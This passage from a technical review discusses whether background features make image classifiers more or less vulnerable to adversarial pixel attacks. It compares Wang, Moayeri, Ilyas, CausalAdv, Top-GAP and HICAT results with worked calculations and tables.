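Here the feature has mean μ for one value and −μ for the other, and Σ is its covariance around each mean. When the feature is a single number, m is the squared ratio of the mean to the standard deviation. A larger m means the two groups overlap less and the feature is easier.

Separability greatly affects accuracy even without attacks. Wang and Wang set ζ to 0.999 in training and tested on data where the spurious feature agreed with the label half the time. Test accuracy was 52.8% with m = 2 for the core feature and 5 for the spurious one, 82.7% with m = 5 for both, and 97.0% with m = 5 for the core feature and 2 for the spurious one.

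Adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attack changes after every update. Wang and colleagues replace it with a two-stage procedure:

1. Find the best linear classifier for the unaltered training data.
2. Shift every training input by the full budget in the direction that most lowers this classifier's score for the correct label.
3. Find the best linear classifier for the shifted data.
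4. Compare the two classifiers on unaltered test data in which the spurious feature agrees with the label half the time.

They apply this with a variance of 1, means between 0.5 and 3, and a budget of 0.01 for l-infinity and 0.01√d for l2, where d is the number of input values. The l-infinity shift improved test accuracy when the correlation was moderate, over a broad range of separability, and when the correlation was strong but the core feature was more separable than the spurious one. When the correlation was strong and the spurious feature was more separable, both shifts lowered accuracy. The l2 shift did not consistently improve accuracy in any setting.

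A rough calculation shows why a moderate correlation helps. Suppose both means are 1 and ζ is 0.7. The spurious feature has the wrong sign 30% of the time, so its average signal is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, compared with 1 for the core feature. An l-infinity attack with a budget of 0.1 subtracts 0.1 from both, which is a quarter of the spurious signal but a tenth of the core signal. An l2 attack shifts each feature in proportion to its weight, so it has little effect on the weaker spurious feature.

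The table applies the two-stage procedure to three cases with one core and one spurious feature. Each cell gives the ratio of spurious to core weight, then the accuracy on the balanced test. The budgets are 0.1 for l-infinity and 0.14 for l2, ten times those Wang and colleagues used, so that the changes are visible. Their printed formula for the accuracy on each group can exceed 100%, apparently because a factor of one half is missing, so the table's values come from maximising accuracy directly.

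| Core mean, spurious mean, ζ | Unaltered training data | l-infinity shift | l2 shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0.70 | 0.21; 83.1% | 0.18; 83.4% | 0.23; 82.9% |
| 2, 1, 0.95 | 0.35; 96.4% | 0.33; 96.5% | 0.36; 96.3% |
| 1, 2, 0.95 | 0.89; 63.0% | 1.26; 57.9% | 1.27; 57.8% |

The directions agree with Wang and colleagues' conditions, but the sizes differ greatly. The l-infinity shift gains at most 0.3 points in the first two cases and loses about 5 in the third. At Wang and colleagues' budget of 0.01, the gain in the first case would be about 0.03 points, far too small to notice in an experiment on photographs.

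### Where the two analyses agree and differ

Moayeri et al. and Wang et al. agree that l2 attacks tend to increase reliance on spurious features. They also agree that the effect of l-infinity attacks depends on how the spurious feature compares with the core feature, and that l-infinity training is harmful when the spurious feature is stronger and the correlation is high.

The two models differ on whether l-infinity training can make a classifier less reliant on spurious features than ordinary training does. In Moayeri and colleagues' regression model it cannot, because the core features already contain all the information the spurious ones could add. In Wang and colleagues' model, the core feature is noisy and sometimes indicates the wrong class, so even the best ordinary classifier uses the spurious feature as extra evidence. This seems closer to real photographs, where a bird may be small,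 blurred or half hidden.

The papers also compare features in different ways. Moayeri and colleagues use scale, which is the size of a feature relative to the attack budget, while separability is the distance between groups relative to their spread. Multiplying a feature by 10 makes it ten times harder to attack but doesn't change its separability. Wang and colleagues fix the variance at 1, so a more separable feature in their tests is always larger too, and we can't determine from their results which of the two properties matters.

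The 2026 experiments all use linear classifiers on synthetic data with two features. In this setting, the two-stage procedure seems to be a fair substitute for adversarial training, since Wang and colleagues found similar patterns when they recomputed the attack at every training step. But they do not prove that the two are equivalent, and a deep network, unlike a linear classifier, can also change its features during training.

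Applying the theory to photographs would require measuring separability in them. Wang and Wang did this indirectly for networks trained without attacks. They trained networks on a version of Waterbirds with ζ at 0.9 and at 0.999, and worked out which values of m would produce the observed test accuracies. These values closely predicted the accuracy at other levels of correlation. Neither paper tried the method on adversarially trained networks.

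## Do backgrounds cause adversarial vulnerability or protect against it?

Backgrounds can do either, depending on how large the background feature is compared with the attack budget and whether backgrounds still match objects when the classifier is in use. The few earlier papers that linked spurious correlations to adversarial attacks mostly treated the correlations as the cause of the vulnerability. Moayeri and colleagues present their reverse effect as evidence against that view, but they and the earlier papers may have studied different features.

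### Features that predict the label but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that attacks succeed because ordinary training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns too faint for people to notice. They define a feature as a function f that turns a picture x into a number. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to every picture:

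$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\min_{\delta} \; y\, f(x+\delta)\right] > 0$$

A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. It helps on ordinary pictures, but an attacker can turn it against the classifier.

Ilyas and colleagues first filtered such features out of CIFAR-10. For each training picture, they took an unrelated picture and adjusted its pixels until an adversarially trained network computed nearly the same internal features for both. The adjusted pictures therefore contained mainly features that the adversarially trained network uses. A new network trained on them in the ordinary way did well on clean test pictures and under attack. When they repeated the procedure using an ordinary network to adjust the pictures, the new network had almost no robustness.

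The second experiment kept only the non-robust features. Each picture was changed slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to another class, and was then given that class as its label, so a picture that still looked like a dog to a person might be labelled "cat". Networks trained on these apparently mislabelled pictures still classified ordinary test pictures well, so the faint changes must have contained patterns that predict the class in real photographs.

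Ilyas and colleagues accept that vulnerability can have other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls attacks "adversarial bugs" if they exploit blind spots in one set of weights rather than features of the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful, since if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone.

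Neither experiment in the 2019 paper concerns backgrounds, and a non-robust feature need not be spurious. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes small patterns entangled with visible features from dataset artefacts that are independent of those features. The fine texture of fur, which is part of the animal, might belong to the first group.

### Causal accounts

*A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and Li, 2020) treats a manipulation of an input as a change to some of the input's causes. The paper's network represents those causes separately from the others, and was more robust to unfamiliar manipulations than ordinary networks were.

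Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *CausalAdv*, apply causal reasoning to imperceptible attacks. They divide the causes of a picture X into content C, which determines the label Y, and style S, which covers everything else:

$$S \rightarrow X \leftarrow C \rightarrow Y$$

Content and style are independent in this diagram, but they become correlated once the image is known. Suppose a dark patch in an image could be either a dog or a shadow. Learning that the light was too flat for shadows makes a dog more likely, although the light has no effect on whether a dog was there. A classifier can exploit such correlations between style and label. Because the attack must stay imperceptible, an attacker can change the style itself very little, but can choose changes under which the learned correlation no longer holds. The paper concludes that vulnerability comes from relying too heavily on these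 correlations.

Much of that conclusion follows from the assumptions. If content alone determines the label, and an attack leaves the content unchanged, whatever the attack exploits must count as style. The diagram also fits matching backgrounds poorly, because it assumes that content and background are independent, and cows, for example, usually stand on grass. Randomised backgrounds satisfy this assumption, but the reverse effect depends on backgrounds that violate it.

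The training method in *CausalAdv* resembles standard adversarial training. If the paper's account covered backgrounds, adversarial training should therefore make networks rely on them less, but for l2 attacks most of the evidence suggests that it makes networks rely on them more.

### Faint patterns and visible backgrounds

Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that the spurious features they found helpful may differ from those that earlier papers blamed for vulnerability. They say the earlier claims were about imperceptible features, whereas a background such as a lake behind a bird is easy to see.

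The tinted CIFAR-10 pictures, where one colour channel is brighter by an amount s, illustrate the definition of a robust feature. The feature f is the average red brightness minus the average green, and y is the class group, coded as +1 or −1. If red and green are balanced in both groups before the tint, and we ignore the cap on brightness, a tint that agrees with the class group in 95% of pictures gives y·f an average of 0.95s − 0.05s = 0.9s. An l-infinity attacker with a budget of 8/255 can shift red and green by 0.031 each in opposite directions, which lowers that average by 0.063.

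| Strength of the tint | Average of y·f on clean pictures | Average under attack | Type of feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (about 64 brightness levels) | 0.225 | 0.162 | Robust |
| 0.05 (about 13 brightness levels) | 0.045 | −0.018 | Non-robust |

The two tints are equally spurious and agree with the label equally often. The attacker can reverse the faint tint but not the strong one, which still indicates the right group under attack. With this budget and correlation, the change from one case to the other happens at a tint strength of about 18 levels.

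Whether a feature is spurious and whether it is robust are therefore separate questions. One would even expect the reverse effect from the 2019 definitions, because a strong tint or a matching background adds a robustly useful feature. In their abstract, Moayeri and colleagues call the earlier claims "incomplete", which seems fair. In the main text, they describe the result as directly at odds with the claim that spurious features lead to vulnerability, but it contradicts only the claim that all spurious features do so.

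Features from a clearly visible background can still be fragile, however. A network may recognise a lake by its overall colour and layout, which a small attack can hardly change, or by fine ripples, which are easier to alter. *Top-GAP* reports a test on bird photographs in which a one-step attack changed either the bird or the background by one brightness level. For an ordinary EfficientNet-B0, the success rates of the two attacks differed by only 1.6 percentage points. Attacking the background can thus fool an ordinary network nearly as often as attacking the object, perhaps partly because backgrounds have more pixels. Adversarial training penalises dependence on fragile details such as ripples, so an adversarially trained network may rely more on the lake's overall colour and layout.

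### Other explanations of the reverse effect

The reverse-effect experiments don't establish how much large backgrounds protect a classifier, even if they can. Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack both rose in all of them. Matching backgrounds make the task easier, and any extra clue that survives the attack should help in both conditions. Larger or sharper objects might produce the same gain. Showing that the background has a special protective effect would require comparing it with a core clue that raises clean accuracy by the same amount.

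The larger gain under attack may also come from the accuracy scale, since accuracy has more room to move near 50% than near 0% or 100%. If so, the gain should be greatest for backbones with about 50% accuracy under attack, and smaller for those that fall to 10% or 20%. The unpublished accuracies could test this. If the gain kept growing as accuracy fell below 50%, scale alone could not explain it. Moayeri and colleagues consider room to move when they discuss small background gaps, but not when they discuss the reverse effect.

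The attack may also have been less effective on one copy than on the other. In *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021) modified PGD by rescaling a network's scores before turning them into probabilities, which changes how strongly each wrong class influences the attack. Under the modified attack, the accuracy of one defence with unusually even probabilities fell from 60.7% to 50.4%, while that of a standard adversarially trained network fell only from 52.1% to 51.8%. A copy fine-tuned on matching backgrounds may well give more confident answers than one fine-tuned on randomised backgrounds, so a single attack could overstate or understate the gap in their robustness. Running several attacks on both copies would show whether this matters.

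Finally, without the crossed tests, the experiments leave open what happens to the same classifier when backgrounds no longer match.

### Taking the background away

Tian and colleagues found that removing backgrounds made attacks harder for one class, cats, which is evidence against backgrounds protecting classifiers in general. Cats were the least robust class in CIFAR-10 under every defence they tested. They noticed that the cats a robust network classified most confidently under attack had pure white backgrounds, so they replaced the backgrounds of all 1,000 test cats with white.

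| Test cats | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Mistaken for dogs under attack | Mistaken for aeroplanes under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original background | 71.0% | 26.2% | 25.4% | 3.4% |
| White background | 74.2% | 40.3% | 13.6% | 7.6% |

Differences in how much room accuracy had to improve cannot easily explain this gain. In log-odds, accuracy rose by 0.64 under attack and by 0.16 on clean pictures, so the effect was about four times as large under attack on that scale too.

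It is less clear what the white background did. It may have removed scenery that cats share with dogs, since mistakes in that direction fell by almost half. It may also have been a clue itself, since the researchers chose white because robustly classified cats already had it. That would make it an example of a background that protects. White pixels may also be hard to attack, because attacks normally keep brightness within the valid range, so an attacker can darken a white pixel but not brighten it.

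The researchers also chose white backgrounds after looking at the same test pictures they used to measure the improvement, and they report the improvement only for cats. Under attack, white backgrounds more than doubled the number of cats mistaken for aeroplanes, so white might not suit every class.

Their experiment on handwritten digits helps explain the mechanism. They added coloured backgrounds so that some digits shared a background and others did not, then trained a network adversarially. Under attack, the network confused digits that had the same background. The backgrounds had much less influence on clean pictures. A distinctive background thus seems to prevent some of the errors that an attacker can cause when classes share a background. This fits both the reverse effect and the improvement for cats, if cats and dogs appear in similar places.

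*Top-GAP* reduces background use by changing the network instead of the images. An ordinary convolutional network averages the evidence for a class over every position in the image. Top-GAP averages only the k positions with the strongest evidence and adds a penalty that pushes the evidence at all other positions towards zero. The table gives its results on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255, without adversarial training.

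| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 50 steps | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 94.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18 with Top-GAP | 95.1% | 51.7% | 31.3% | 34.3% |

The drop from 51.7% to 31.3% means that 20 steps were too few to find the worst changes, and an even longer attack might lower the accuracy further. Square Attack, which searches without gradients, also leaves about a third of the pictures correctly classified, which is some evidence that the robustness does not come entirely from gradients that mislead PGD. A combination of stronger attacks would be a better test.

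It is also unclear whether reduced background use caused the gain. The new pooling changes how every part of the picture contributes, and the CIFAR-10 test didn't separate objects from backgrounds. The method did raise accuracy on bird photographs with changed backgrounds, from 52.1% to 56.4% for EfficientNet-B0 and from 46.8% to 52.0% for ResNet-18. These networks differ from the ones in the table, so the evidence for reduced background use and the strongest evidence for robustness come from separate experiments.

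### Helpful and harmful context

Backgrounds may help with some classes and not others. Luo and colleagues tested a network on images without backgrounds, and they call the context supportive for classes that lost a lot of accuracy and spurious for classes that lost little or gained. Their examples are snowploughs, which are easier to recognise in snow, and sewing machines, whose surroundings distract the network. Each class had 50 photographs, so a single photograph changes its accuracy by 2 percentage points, and some of the largest gains and losses are probably due to chance.

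Their method, HICAT, applies this idea to adversarial training. It takes the network's scores for a picture altered to make the network more confident in the right answer, then subtracts a share w of the scores for the background alone. It trains the network to give similar answers on attacked pictures. HICAT estimates w for each picture, whereas an earlier method, DHAT, always subtracts the full background scores (w = 1). UIAT uses the same kind of confidence-raising changes but doesn't subtract the background scores.

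| Method | Background scores subtracted | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UIAT | None | 82.94% | 52.17% | 62.64% | 40.18% |
| DHAT | All | 83.95% | 53.10% | 65.90% | 41.70% |
| HICAT | Varies by picture | 85.92% | 54.56% | 67.12% | 42.85% |

The attack was AutoAttack, with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. DHAT and HICAT also contain a term that separates object scores from background scores, so the subtraction is not the only difference between the first two rows. A more direct comparison is between versions of HICAT, which scored 52.99% on CIFAR-10 under attack with fixed weights, 53.73% with one weight per class, and 54.56% with one weight per picture. These differences are small, but they suggest that suppressing every background equally is not the best approach.

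The estimate of w depends more on whether the object adds evidence for the correct class than on whether the background does. It compares a second network's confidence in that class for the whole picture with its confidence for the background alone. The formula gives a value close to 1 ("supportive") whenever confidence is higher for the whole picture, and close to −1 whenever it is higher for the background alone. A cow on a beach would therefore usually count as having a supportive background, because a beach alone hardly suggests a cow. HICAT's accuracy gains don't depend on this interpretation, but they are weaker evidence for dividing context into helpful and harmful than the paper suggests.

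Xiao and colleagues point out that people also use context and may need it when an object is blurred or distorted. An adversarial attack damages the evidence from the object too, so a reliable background could become more useful.

### Attackers who control the scene or the training data

A background protects only against attackers who cannot change it much. In a test by Xiao and colleagues, an attacker who left the object unchanged and searched for the most misleading background could fool the network on 87.5% of objects. The most effective insect background made a ResNet-50 classify 52% of non-insect objects as insects, but most insect backgrounds fooled it much less often. The 87.5% figure is therefore a worst case and a poor guide to the error rate on a randomly chosen background.

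Relying on backgrounds can both protect a classifier and make it vulnerable. If a network uses the lake behind a bird to classify it, small changes to the bird are less likely to fool the network, but moving the bird to a forest is more likely to. Which effect matters more depends on what the attacker can do. Someone who uploads a digital photograph can alter its pixels or replace its background, while someone who can only place an object in front of a camera may find it easier to choose the setting.

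A similar tension appears with backdoors, which are patterns an attacker adds to some training pictures so that the network associates them with a class. *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020) reports that networks more resistant to adversarial attacks can be less resistant to backdoors. The conference's meta-review offers a narrower reading, in which robust networks rely on different features and so tend to learn planted patterns that consistently accompany one class. That would fit the results on backgrounds, since a network that can no longer use fragile details would be more likely to use any large, consistent pattern that remains.

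In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that two methods for protecting rare combinations of object and background also gave extra weight to maliciously planted examples, because both kinds of example are hard to learn. Defences that discard suspicious examples removed genuine rare ones, such as waterbirds on land. When training data comes from untrusted sources, people who use methods that protect rare combinations should therefore check the examples those methods select.

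### If backgrounds stay the same in use, and if they do not

If a classifier works in a fixed setting, such as a camera above one conveyor belt, and backgrounds will keep matching the labels as they did in training, there is little reason to remove them. They probably raise clean accuracy, and they may raise accuracy under small pixel attacks, especially with an adversarially trained backbone. The size of the second benefit is uncertain, so a practitioner would have to measure it on the actual classifier. That benefit also disappears if the attacker can change the setting.

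For most other uses, a few unusual backgrounds can cancel the benefit. Suppose that training on matching backgrounds gains G points on matching pictures and loses L points on pictures with random backgrounds. It pays off overall only if the share of matching pictures is greater than

$$\frac{L}{G+L}$$

Xiao and colleagues' clean results for networks trained from scratch give G = 3.07 and L = 20.17, so at least 87% of the pictures would need matching backgrounds. If an attack raised G to 10 points and left L unchanged, the minimum would still be 67%. The values of G and L under attack are unknown, but the crossed tests would measure them.

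When a classifier will be used on images with varied backgrounds, it is safer to train it on varied backgrounds, and adversarial training does not replace this. Practitioners should then separately measure accuracy under attack on images with unusual backgrounds.

An ordinary test set can also fail to reveal associations that are rare in the training data. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added an artificial pattern to a few training pictures of one class. A network could learn to associate the pattern with that class from just one to three such pictures out of 50,000 or more. Accuracy on ordinary test pictures hardly changed, but it fell significantly when all of them contained the pattern. Adding random noise to the training pictures or penalising large weights reduced the effect. A classifier meant for changing surroundings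 therefore needs test pictures that show familiar objects on backgrounds from other classes, even if its training data looks well balanced.
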